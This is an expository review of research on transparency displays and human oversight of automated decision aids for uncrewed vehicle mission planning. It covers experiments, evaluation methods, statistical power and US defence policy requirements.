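In the vehicle task, telling operators to check the display carefully did not make their decisions more accurate. Designers can instead change what the operator has to do. One proposal is to hide some of the aid's reasoning until the operator asks for it, in the hope that people study information more closely when they have chosen to see it. Another is to show the aid's analysis without a recommendation, so the operator has to work out an answer from the evidence.

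### Letting operators choose what to see

With adaptable transparency, the operator chooses between a basic and a fuller display on each mission. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* predicted that this would improve accuracy, because someone who asks for the fuller display presumably thinks it is worth reading. People in the pilot study had been reluctant to ask, so the fuller display was designed to appear immediately and add little clutter.

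In Experiment 1, participants previewed the weights and hazards, rated the mission's difficulty from 1 to 10, and then chose low or high transparency. They had to choose before the advice appeared, so they couldn't base the choice on whether Plan A looked odd. In Experiment 2, participants started each mission with low transparency and could switch to high at any time, including after comparing Plan A with their own answer.

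| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 73 | 88 |
| Missions on which they chose high transparency | 39 per cent | 43 per cent |
| Participants who never chose it | 12 | 21 |
| Participants who always chose it | 4 | 12 |

People mostly wanted more information when a mission looked hard. Among those who used both displays in Experiment 1, missions on which they chose high transparency had an average difficulty rating of 5.5, compared with 3.9 for the others. In Experiment 2, 63 per cent of those who used the fuller display at least once said they based the choice on difficulty.

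Opening the graph only when a mission looks difficult is a sensible way to save arithmetic, but it may not help much with catching errors. Suppose that time counts for 80 per cent of a decision and the aid has omitted the only storm on the ground vehicle's path. The mission looks easy, so the operator doesn't open the graph. The operator could still find the error by doing one sum from the map, but an operator who skips that sum has no chance of noticing that a symbol is missing from the graph.

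Letting people choose the transparency level did not improve accuracy. In both experiments, sensitivity and correct rejection rates did not differ significantly from those with either fixed display. The hit rate in Experiment 1 was 0.91 when participants chose, compared with 0.92 for fixed high transparency and 0.88 for fixed low transparency. If choosing had no effect of its own, a mixture of 39 per cent high and 61 per cent low transparency should give a hit rate of about 0.90, close to the observed rate.

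A benefit could also be hard to detect because people rarely chose the fuller display. If it raised the hit rate by five points whenever someone chose it, the average gain over low transparency in Experiment 2 would be only about two points.

The researchers could not simply compare missions on which people had chosen high and low transparency, because the high-transparency missions were probably harder and came disproportionately from certain participants. A future experiment could grant a random half of the requests for high transparency and refuse the rest. Comparing the two groups would show how much the fuller display helps when people want it.

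Choosing the transparency level may also add to workload. In Experiment 1, participants reported a higher workload after the block in which they chose the level than after the fixed block, which had twice as many missions. Experiment 2 measured workload after every mission and found no significant difference. Trust in Experiment 2 was higher with adaptable than with fixed low transparency, but participants were no better at rejecting bad advice.

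Participants could choose what information to see, and they mostly chose to see less. They may have declined the graph on missions they could easily solve without it, so this doesn't show that they supervised the aid badly. The researchers suspect that people may be poor judges of when they need help. They suggest displaying a difficulty rating for each mission, perhaps based on how well the operator has done on similar missions without the aid.

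### Requests compared with a fixed sequence

Vered, Howe and colleagues (2020), in *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents*, compared two kinds of transparency in a simulation with several vehicles. Participants either requested information as they needed it (demand-driven transparency) or had to step through the explanation in a fixed order (sequential transparency). According to *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, participants who could request information chose high transparency on 68 per cent of trials. They decided faster and trusted the system more than those who followed the fixed order, with similar accuracy.

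A short report by the same researchers in a set of workshop papers, *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018), describes an experiment of this kind in more detail. Thirty-six students used various uninhabited vehicles to watch over sites on land and at sea. An agent proposed two plans, and the students had to pick the better one or say that neither was suitable. They could open tabs showing the facts the agent had used, what it had inferred from them, and what it predicted would happen.

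| | On request | Fixed order | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance (per cent) | 55.0 | 50.6 | 0.31 |
| Response time | 55.5 | 65.0 | 0.04 |
| Trust | 4.04 | 3.66 | 0.01 |
| Usability | 2.23 | 2.13 | 0.25 |

Response times were about 15 per cent shorter and trust was higher when people could ask for information. The workshop report describes the system as much easier to use in this condition, but the usability difference was small and not significant.

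These results are compatible with the Western Australian ones because the two studies made different comparisons. Vered and colleagues showed that people were faster when they chose which information to see than when they followed a fixed order. The Western Australian researchers compared choosing with displays that people could read in any order, and found no significant difference in the time for correct decisions. Suppose an explanation has four pages that take 10 seconds each to read, and an operator needs only two of them. Skipping the other two saves 20 seconds compared with reading all four. But an operator who has all four pages in view can also skip two, and might save just as much time.

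The figures of 68 per cent and roughly 40 per cent aren't directly comparable either. Vered and colleagues made their scenario complex enough that people would have to rely on the agent, and an operator who requested nothing saw its plans with no explanation. In the Western Australian task, the map and weights contained everything needed to solve the mission, even with low transparency. People may therefore have asked more often in the first study because they had a greater need to, rather than because of how the request worked.

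Neither study solves the problem that an operator who suspects nothing has no reason to ask. *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* also describes Allied IMPACT, a system for supervising more than a dozen vehicles that is meant to give the operator a reason. The software records which reports and calculations led to each output. When an updated intelligence report means that an aircraft's task should be reviewed, the software notifies the operator that an explanation of the change is available. This would help only with changes the software has registered, so it would not alert the operator to a storm missing from its data.

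The software could also show more information automatically when it detects signs of high workload, such as changes in pupil size. But Vogl (2026) points out in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* that detecting a change in an operator's condition doesn't show that intervening will help.

### The case for withholding the recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that the recommendation is part of the problem. An operator choosing between UGV 1 and UAV 2 has to decide which suits the mission. Once the aid recommends UGV 1, the operator also has to decide whether the aid is right, and may concentrate on UGV 1 without properly considering UAV 2. An explanation can make this worse if it gives only the reasons for choosing UGV 1.

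Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which gives evidence for and against whichever options the person wants to consider and doesn't necessarily recommend one. A display might show that UGV 1 is faster and uses less fuel but is easier to discover. The operator could then ask for the same information about UAV 2. With a larger fleet, the software could first rule out clearly unsuitable vehicles, as long as it left more than one.

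Part of the argument comes from research on how experts decide. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on one explanation of a problem did poorly, and those who kept every possibility open did not do much better. The best trainees quickly settled on an explanation and then looked for evidence against it. A vehicle display that supported this approach would make it easy for operators to find evidence against choosing the vehicle they favour.

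People also seem to treat an AI system's explanation as a substitute for the evidence. In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants agreed with the AI's advice on 50 per cent of trials when they reported using the evidence and 64 per cent when they did not. When they did not use it, they relied most often on the AI's explanation. This fits Miller's concern, but participants chose when to use the evidence, so they may have turned to it when the advice already looked doubtful. The lower agreement would be an improvement only if the advice they rejected was wrong.

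Miller acknowledges that evaluative AI requires more effort and that people may ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations. In a survey during one of his talks, only three of more than 100 people preferred a friend who gives them an answer and defends it to one who comments on the ideas they already have. But people who prefer the second friend may still want a quick answer at work. Miller also cites an experiment in which participants least liked the designs that best reduced overreliance.

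He recommends the approach for medium- and high-stakes decisions that people make infrequently and have time to explore. Planning a mission the day before could qualify, but reassigning a vehicle in 25 seconds does not, even if the stakes are high.

### Showing the evidence for every option

Le, Miller and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Towards the New XAI* (2024). Members of the public judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw a model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence but not the prediction. The third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without a prediction.

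The display gave a "weight of evidence" for each feature of a house:

weight = ln[P(feature | option is right) / P(feature | option is wrong)]

A weight is positive if it supports the option and negative if it counts against it. Suppose a storm lay on the ground vehicle's path in 20 per cent of the past missions where that vehicle was the right choice, and in 60 per cent of those where it was the wrong one. The weight of a storm is then ln(0.20/0.60), or -1.10. If a short route has a weight of +0.69, the two weights add up to -0.41. If both vehicles were equally likely to be right beforehand and the features are independent, the ground vehicle has a 40 per cent chance of being the right choice.

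People who saw evidence for every price made more accurate judgements than either of the other groups. They also followed the model's mistakes less often than people who saw its prediction, though they were slightly more likely to go against it when it was right. Miller hoped for these benefits, but it is uncertain whether they would carry over to vehicle assignment, because the house-pricing task had no routes to check on a map and did not require decisions within seconds.

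Hiding the recommendation also conceals less when there are only two options. Anyone who adds up the weights in the vehicle example can see that the model favours the aircraft. If the storm report is wrong, the total will be wrong too, and an operator who relies on that total will make the same mistake as one who follows a recommendation.

### The vehicle task with and without recommendations

In their 2025 experiment, Gegoff and colleagues tested whether people use the analysis better without a recommendation. They assigned 142 students to three groups, which saw no extra information (low transparency), a medium amount or a high amount, as in the displays described earlier. Each participant completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without.

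When there was a recommendation, it was right on 82.5 per cent of missions. The graphs contained the same kinds of errors in both halves of the experiment, with and without the recommendation. After choosing a vehicle, participants in the medium and high groups had three seconds to say whether the information had been accurate.

| Measure | With recommendations | Without recommendations |
|---|---|---|
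| Chose the right vehicle | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Correctly judged the information's accuracy | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Seconds per correct decision | 16.1 | 17.4 |
| Usability (out of 100) | 61.5 | 58.5 |

All four differences were statistically significant. The second and fourth rows leave out the group with no extra information. Recommendations did not significantly affect trust or workload.

Gegoff and colleagues interpret the better judgements of accuracy as a sign that people examined the information more closely when they had no recommendation. People without recommendations also reported a higher workload with extra information than without it, which could mean that they were working harder to use it. However, the effect on their judgements was very small, at one percentage point, or about one more correct judgement in every 100 missions.

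The experiment may also have understated the effect. Participants knew they would have to judge the information after every mission, which gave them a reason to examine it even when they had a recommendation. Operators don't normally have to make that judgement, and might scrutinise the figures much less once they have been told which vehicle to send. But a recommendation could also affect the answer without affecting scrutiny, since someone who has just accepted UGV 1 might be inclined to say that the figures supporting it were accurate.

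Closer scrutiny did not lead to better choices. People who had extra information chose the right vehicle significantly more often than people who had none when they also received recommendations, but there was no significant difference without recommendations. The reported statistics imply gains of roughly five points with recommendations and two points or less without. Gegoff and colleagues had predicted that extra information would be more useful without recommendations.

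The effect of extra information did not differ significantly between displays with and without a recommendation (interaction p = 0.28), so these results don't show that extra information only works alongside a recommendation. One effect can be significant and another not, even if the difference between them is due to chance. The results don't support the original prediction, but they don't establish the opposite either.

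If the pattern is real, it may be because people recheck their own sums when the aid recommends the vehicle they didn't choose. Without a recommendation, the graph helps with the separate scores but doesn't reveal a mistake in the final sum.

Researchers could test this by revealing the display in stages. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a study that used such a design to separate the effect of an AI system's prediction from that of its explanation. In the vehicle task, participants could choose using only the map, then choose again after seeing the recommendation and again after seeing the graph. The changes between answers would show which information corrected mistakes and which introduced them.

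### Accuracy and oversight can move in different directions

The four-point gain from recommendations covers all missions, including the large majority on which the aid was right. For oversight, the important missions are those on which its figures favour the wrong vehicle. The next table gives two invented sets of results that both match the averages of 0.85 and 0.89:

| | Aid is right: without recommendation | Aid is right: with recommendation | Aid is wrong: without recommendation | Aid is wrong: with recommendation |
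|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations weaken oversight | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Recommendations strengthen oversight | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

In the first case, a commander might reasonably give up some accuracy to catch more of the aid's errors. In the second, withholding the recommendation would worsen performance on both kinds of mission. Correct rejection rates can't show which case applies, because people can't reject a recommendation they haven't received. Researchers would have to compare how often people chose the right vehicle on the same faulty missions with and without the recommendation.

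*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) examined more than accuracy, using a different task. Its 290 participants judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had no AI assistance, some could explore the evidence without a recommendation, and three groups received recommendations in different forms. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time.

Accuracy and sensitivity didn't differ significantly between the groups, but all three groups with recommendations needed less evidence than people working alone to say that a theme was present. The shift in the response criterion, c, was smallest with a bare recommendation (-0.19) and largest when an explanation came with it (-0.34). People who explored the evidence without a recommendation showed no significant shift. They also took the longest, averaging 48.5 seconds, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only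 a recommendation.

Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias and argue that effective oversight depends on people keeping a stable standard of evidence. But their c measures a tendency to say that a theme is present, whether or not the AI has said so, while c in the vehicle experiments measures a tendency to agree with the AI. A lower threshold also isn't necessarily worse. The baseline c was 1.16, which is very cautious. If themes were present about half the time and both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the best c would be 0, and the recommendations would have moved people slightly closer to it.

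The experiment shows that a recommendation can change which mistakes people make without changing how many they make. This change could matter more than the accuracy score to a commander who is much more worried about sending a vehicle into danger than about a delay.

### Choosing before seeing the advice

Operators could also make their own choice first and see the aid's answer afterwards. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a decision before they can rely on the aid. Other forms make people wait for the recommendation or ask for it. Le and colleagues note that deciding first has reduced reliance on wrong advice in several studies, but that radiologists who did so tended to underuse good advice.

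Miller suggests a version in which the software intervenes only if it disagrees strongly enough with the person's choice. Suppose an operator alone is right on 85 per cent of missions, the aid is right on 82.5 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. Over 100 missions with two vehicles, they would compare as follows:

| | Missions | Does the software intervene? |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 70 | No |
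| Only the operator is right | 15 | Yes |
| Only the aid is right | 12 | Yes |
| Both are wrong | 3 | No |

If the software intervened at every disagreement, the operator would have to recheck 27 missions. Resolving 80 per cent of them correctly would bring overall accuracy to about 92 per cent. The operator would also have solved every mission without the aid, which would keep them in practice but lose the time a recommendation saves.

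Comparing the operator's choice with the aid's is a weak check when their mistakes are not independent. If both rely on the same faulty weather report, they will tend to choose the same wrong vehicle, and the software will have no disagreement to report.

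## Designing and testing a decision support display

Before designers can decide what to put on a transparency display, they need to predict how the aid will go wrong. The table does this for a planner that scores vehicles with a formula:

| Likely error | Independent evidence | What to display | What the operator should be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner omits a storm that the map shows | The map | The hazards the planner counted | Add the storm and recalculate |
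| The planner and the map share an old weather report | A second weather service | The report's age and any disagreement between the services | Choose which report to use |
| The weights no longer match the commander's priorities | The latest order | The order next to the current weights | Change the weights |
| The formula ignores a promise to avoid a village | The message about the promise | The restrictions the planner applied | Draw a no-go area |
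| The records list a camera that a technician has removed | The vehicle's own equipment check | The time and result of the last check | Mark the vehicle as unsuitable |

If designers can't fill in the second column for an error, a display is unlikely to reveal that error, because the operator has nothing independent to check the aid against. The designers then have to add a source of data, fix the planner or restrict its use.

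### Listing the likely errors

Fault logs can supply part of this list, and operators can supply more. For *Avoiding automation surprise*, Grindley, Phillips and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine pilots of medium and large uncrewed aircraft, five of them from the Royal Air Force. Each pilot described one occasion when they decided to intervene in automated flight and one when the system prompted them to. Of the nine interventions pilots began themselves, three were to avoid bad weather, three dealt with a failure the system hadn't yet reported, and two corrected a user's entry error. A vehicle planner can also calculate correctly from a wrong entry, so the list should include operators' own mistakes.

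Interviews uncover only the errors that somebody noticed. To find others, designers could replay old missions, change one input at a time and count how often the recommendation changes. If deleting a storm changed the recommended vehicle on 120 of 1,000 missions, and a 10 per cent error in fuel consumption changed it on only 8, the display should give much more space to storms than to fuel.

### Finding independent evidence

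The pilots' accounts showed that old or incorrect sensor data can be hard to notice. Grindley and colleagues recommend that the software check for such data, for example by comparing redundant sources, and report what it finds.

Kondratyev, Khekert and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Fault-Tolerant Multisensor Fusion for Human–Machine Decision Support*, tested this kind of self-checking on a vessel with 24 data channels, including satellite positioning, radar and cameras. They degraded one or more sensors in 16 of 40 runs. The software identified a fault in all 64 records taken while one was active, with an average delay of about three seconds. It handed more control to the operator when its position estimate was no longer reliable.

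A vehicle planner could similarly compare two weather services and warn the operator when only one reports a storm. The operator would get no warning if both services missed the storm. Kondratyev and colleagues didn't measure workload or trust, so their results don't show how well people cope with such warnings.

### Choosing the form of the display

Operators sometimes need to see how a figure has changed as well as its current value. The pilots Grindley and colleagues interviewed often lacked this history, which made developing faults harder to spot. On a vehicle display, a small graph could show that the ground vehicle's lead in travel time had shrunk from ten minutes to two over the last three weather reports. An operator who saw only the current two-minute lead would have less reason to doubt it would last.

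Operators also need to know what a normal value looks like. Kaber, in *Utility of Automation Function Transparency and Usability in Supervisory Control*, compared three interfaces for an uncrewed aircraft, using 48 people who had never supervised one:

| How the interface showed system readings | Warnings detected | Seconds to detect a warning | Workload (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value only | 81 per cent | 9.7 | 49 |
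| Value and normal range | 92 per cent | 9.8 | 44 |
| Value, normal range and an alert icon | 95 per cent | 4.1 | 37 |

Showing the normal range helped people detect more warnings, and the icon helped them do so faster. The workload scores are harder to interpret because the interfaces differed in other ways. For example, the one with icons also measured distances automatically, which is extra automation rather than transparency. An icon that appears only when a value is out of range would not reveal a sensor frozen at a normal value.

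Kaber also describes a checklist of about 300 criteria that a novice can apply to an interface in roughly two and a half hours. Designers can use it to find obvious faults before testing the interface with operators. However, some of the guidelines behind it conflict, and there is little evidence about which ones affect performance most.

### Deciding whether to recommend

Recommendations made people slightly more accurate overall in the Western Australian vehicle task, but designers also have to consider what operators will need to know later. In *Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications*, Roth and Schulte (2022) had ten military helicopter pilots fly simulated missions with three drones. Other units asked to borrow the drones, and the pilots had to fit these requests into their own plans. They did this with no help, several workable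 plans to choose from, or a single proposal they could modify.

Pilots responded 29 per cent faster with several plans, and 34 per cent faster with one proposal, than with no help. The researchers also froze the simulation and asked the pilots to mark where the drones were. Their position errors were about 25 per cent larger with one proposal than with no help, but no larger with several plans. Roth and Schulte suspect that pilots remember a plan better if they had to work out the reasons for it.

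With only ten pilots, none of these differences was statistically significant. They still suggest that a choice of plans might suit operators who have to take over when a plan fails, while a recommendation might suit quick decisions that need no follow-up. Designers have less reason to add confidence labels or let operators choose the level of transparency, because neither made people more accurate overall in the vehicle task.

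### Letting operators do more than accept or reject

An operator who finds an error needs a way to correct it. Clare and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested whether operators should be able to change a planner's objectives during a mission. Thirty participants used the four-vehicle simulation in which operators search for targets, track them and approve strikes.

Ten participants had a planner with fixed objectives. The other 20 could change the priority of five objectives: covering new ground, carrying out the operator's search requests, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. Ten could select only one objective at a time, and ten could select any combination. A selected objective had a weight of 1 and a deselected one had a weight of 0.05, except that destroying targets had a weight of 0 when deselected so that the planner wouldn't plan attacks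 without permission.

Each participant completed two 20-minute missions, one with constant orders and one with orders that changed every five minutes. The three groups didn't differ significantly in the area they searched or in the number of targets they found, tracked or destroyed. Participants who could change the objectives were better at reclassifying unknown targets when new intelligence arrived, which suggests they had a better grasp of the situation. Those who could combine objectives also rated their performance and confidence highest. The extra control did not measurably increase workload.

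When the orders put searching first, participants limited to one objective found the most targets in the first five minutes. But they changed the objectives about 28 times per mission, compared with 12 times for those who could combine them, and three of the ten destroyed a hostile target while their orders forbade it, which nobody in the other two groups did. Clare and colleagues think the extra interaction probably increased the chance of a mistake. It might be safer for the software to enforce a ban on strikes until someone lifts it, so that operators don't have to remember it while they adjust priorities.

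Operators may also like having this kind of control more than they benefit from it. Clare and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which six people planned missions for several aircraft. The participants rated the interface with the most control over the objectives highest, but they made their best plans, judged by mission time and target value, with an interface that lacked that control. The participants may have been considering other factors, such as risk.

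Changing the weights can't correct faulty data. In the storm mission, an aid that omits the storm rates Vehicle 1 better on both time and discoverability, and will recommend it unless fuel carries more than half the total weight. To get Vehicle 2, an operator who can change only the weights would have to pretend that fuel was the top priority. One of the MIT participants complained about having to "trick" the planner in this way. It would be better to let the operator add the storm, which would make the aid switch to Vehicle 2.

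In a larger fleet, an operator who rejects a plan needs useful alternatives. Roth and Schulte point out that a very similar plan will probably have the same problem that led the operator to reject the first, so their software can offer the best plan for each available drone. Operators could also try out a change before committing to it. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes a test in which participants explored solutions to power-grid problems in a "study mode" before applying them to the simulated grid.

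### When a fuller display stops paying

Experiment 1 in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* can be used to weigh a display's benefit when advice is right against its possible harm when advice is wrong. The aid was right on 80 of every 100 missions, and high transparency raised the hit rate by 0.04, which adds 3.2 correct acceptances per 100 missions (80 × 0.04).

The false alarm rate, inferred earlier from the hit rate and response bias, also rose by about 0.0455. This adds about 0.91 wrong acceptances over the 20 missions with wrong advice.

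Let the cost of rejecting right advice be 1 and the cost of accepting wrong advice be Q. The net benefit of high transparency per 100 missions is then:

benefit = 3.2 - 0.91 × Q

| Cost of accepting wrong advice (Q) | Net benefit per 100 missions |
|---|---|
| 1 | +2.3 |
| 3.5 | 0 |
| 10 | -5.9 |

The fuller display is worthwhile if either mistake would only delay a search by a few minutes, but not if accepting a bad plan could mean losing a vehicle and rejecting a good one would only cause a delay.

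The break-even point of 3.5 is very uncertain because the difference in correct rejections was not significant (p = 0.09 across all three conditions) and the false alarm rates are inferred from group averages. High transparency would be beneficial at any value of Q if it had no real effect on rejections, but only below a Q of about 1.8 if it added twice as many wrong acceptances as estimated.

The break-even point also depends on the aid's reliability, p:

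Q = (p × rise in hit rate) / [(1 - p) × rise in false alarm rate]

With the same increases, the display would stop giving a net benefit at a Q of about 1.3 for a 60 per cent reliable aid and about 17 for a 95 per cent reliable one. Operators would probably behave differently with these aids, so designers should measure the rates again if the aid's reliability changes.

### A test plan

A test of a new display should compare at least three conditions: no aid, the aid with the existing display, and the aid with the new one. Each operator should practise until their performance levels off, then work in all three conditions, in an order that varies between operators.

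The missions have to be equally hard in each condition. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* used three sets of 50 missions with similar weights, hazards and types of error, and rotated the sets among the conditions so that a harder set would not put any one display at a disadvantage.

Testers should seed the missions with errors from the designers' list, including some that the new display ought to reveal and some that it can't. The test also needs some harmless errors, as in the Western Australian task. Testers should spread the errors evenly across easy and difficult conditions. Kondratyev and colleagues had bad weather in all their trials with sensor faults and calm or moderate weather in the rest, so they warn against attributing differences in accuracy to the faults alone.

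The missions without the aid should include some on which its advice would have been wrong. The next table shows why. The results with the aid are close to those implied by Experiment 1, while the results without it are invented:

| Share of missions with the right choice | No aid | Existing display | New display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid's advice is right, or would be | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Aid's advice is wrong, or would be | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
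| All missions, with an 80 per cent reliable aid | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The new display has the best overall score. But when the aid is wrong, operators do much worse with either display than they would alone, so the bad advice is leading them into mistakes. Testers can see this only if they report hits and correct rejections separately and compare both with unaided results.

Testers should also agree on a value for Q before they see the results. Otherwise they could choose one that favours the display they prefer.

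### Why changes in rejection are hard to detect

Fifty missions with an 80 per cent reliable aid give each participant 40 right recommendations and only 10 wrong ones. For someone with a true hit rate of 0.90 and a true correct rejection rate of 0.70, the standard errors due to chance are:

hit rate: √(0.90 × 0.10 / 40) = 0.047

correct rejection rate: √(0.70 × 0.30 / 10) = 0.145

The measured correct rejection rate is therefore about three times as noisy as the hit rate.

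*Adaptable Automation Transparency* reports that, according to a calculation made before the experiments, 73 participants would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.43 on the accuracy of automation use. This effect size was based on the same researchers' earlier studies. Here, d is the average change between displays divided by the standard deviation of the participants' individual changes.

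For correct rejections, chance alone would give the individual changes a standard deviation of about 0.145 × √2, or 0.205. A d of 0.43 is then a change of almost nine percentage points, about twice the fall of roughly 4.5 points implied by Experiment 1. With 73 participants, a test would detect a fall of 4.5 points slightly less than half the time, even if the true fall were the same for every participant.

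To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the display's effect, testers would need about 160 participants who each saw 10 wrong recommendations per display, or about 40 who each saw 40 per display. Each of those 40 people would have to complete 200 missions with each display. The test would need to be larger still if the display affected people differently, as it probably would.

Testers could get more data by making the aid wrong on half the missions, but operators would probably check such an aid much more closely than the one they will use in the field. A better option is for testers to decide in advance how large a loss they can tolerate, such as five points, and approve the display only if the confidence interval excludes any larger loss. With 73 participants and an observed loss of 4.5 points, the 95 per cent interval would run from a loss of about nine points to roughly no change.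 The display would fail this test even though the loss was not statistically significant.

### From students to trained operators

The Western Australian researchers acknowledge that experts may use transparency differently from their student participants. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) report control room experiments with professional operators in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. Transparency helped with individual components but not with an agent that ran the whole plant.

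Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that transparency may be a powerful remedy for hidden automation at the component level, but they warn developers not to assume that it works for agents. A vehicle planner that weighs several factors and proposes a mission is more like an agent than a component, so designers shouldn't assume that the favourable results for components apply to it.

Trained operators may also respond differently to an aid's reliability. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 US Army aviators who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. The aviators managed four tasks at once, including tracking a target, and could hand any of them over to automation. They used the automation about as much when it was 70 per cent reliable as when it was 90 per cent reliable, and their trust ratings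 didn't predict how much they used it.

Each trial lasted only about five minutes, which may have been too short for the aviators to notice the difference in reliability. Handing over a task is also different from judging a recommendation. But trust and use were only weakly related, which is a good reason not to approve a display just because experienced operators say they trust it appropriately.

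Operators' backgrounds also matter. In *Exploring the relationship between operator experience, propensity to trust automation*, Grindley, Cherrett and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38 operators of uncrewed aircraft. Those with at least 100 hours of experience in crewed aircraft rated uncrewed systems as less trustworthy than the others did, although the two groups were equally inclined to trust automation in general. A test that recruited only former pilots might therefore underestimate how readily other operators would accept the aid's advice.

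Trained operators are scarce, so tests with them are often too small to detect modest effects. If 12 operators each judged 40 wrong recommendations per display, the test could reliably detect only a change of about nine percentage points or more in the rate of correct rejections. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission addresses the shortage by testing novices and operational staff as well as formerly licensed operators and other people with nuclear expertise. Developers of vehicle displays could similarly use students to compare many designs, then test the best ones with current and retired operators in a realistic simulator.

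### Larger fleets and unforeseen errors

Suppose there are six vehicles, so rejecting a wrong recommendation no longer guarantees the right choice. An operator rejects 14 of 20 wrong recommendations but picks the best of the remaining vehicles in only 60 per cent of those cases, and so sends the right vehicle on about 8 of the 20 missions. The correct rejection rate is still 0.70, but the success rate is only 0.42. Tests with larger fleets should report both rates.

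Seeded errors are easier to anticipate than many errors in the field, because participants learn what kinds to expect. To see how operators handle an unexpected error, testers could leave one type out of the training and introduce it once, near the end of the session. Someone who didn't design the display should choose that type, since the designers are likely to think of errors that their display already reveals.

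An error can surprise an operator only once, so each operator provides a single yes-or-no result. If 40 per cent of operators would catch the error with one display and 60 per cent with another, testers would need about 95 operators per display for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A smaller test could still be useful if the testers asked each operator afterwards what they noticed and why they accepted or rejected the plan.

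Designers can't rely on training to make up for poor transparency. In the Boeing 737 MAX 8 accidents of 2018 and 2019, automatic flight-control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of faulty sensor data, and professional crews could not recover. *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* describes the accidents as a catastrophic failure of transparency and draws lessons from them for the nuclear industry.

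### What US defence rules require

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems but not unarmed platforms, so it would not apply to a planner that only sends unarmed aircraft to search an area. It could well apply to a planner that assigns armed aircraft to targets. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

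Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". To support informed decisions about engaging targets, the interface must:

- be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by clearly showing which actions they need to take and which the system will take
- provide transparent feedback on the system's status
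- provide clear procedures for turning system functions on and off.

These requirements call for much less than a full transparency display. A screen that showed Plan A, the status of each vehicle and a clear way to stop the mission might meet them without showing why the planner chose Plan A. The directive also doesn't set a minimum rate at which operators must catch bad recommendations.

A separate Department of Defense provision requires that "relevant personnel" be able to inspect, audit and explain the technology and data behind a system. In an annotated version of the directive, Scharre (2023) notes that this provision was new and connects it to the difficulty of explaining deep neural networks. Relevant personnel could include engineers and investigators, whose needs differ from those of an operator with 25 seconds to decide. A detailed log, for example, could satisfy investigators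 without helping the operator reject a bad plan. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) makes a similar distinction for nuclear plants between operators, who need to understand and predict the automation, and regulators, who need to be able to trace, after a failure, what it did.

The directive sets stricter requirements for testing. Developers must show that a system works as expected in realistic conditions and against adversaries who adapt to it. An adversary might feed false positions to the planner, so the seeded errors should include deliberate deception as well as accidental faults. Developers must also test changes made after the initial operational tests. Replacing a planner's weather feed or retraining its model could change the errors that operators have to catch, even if their screen looks the same.
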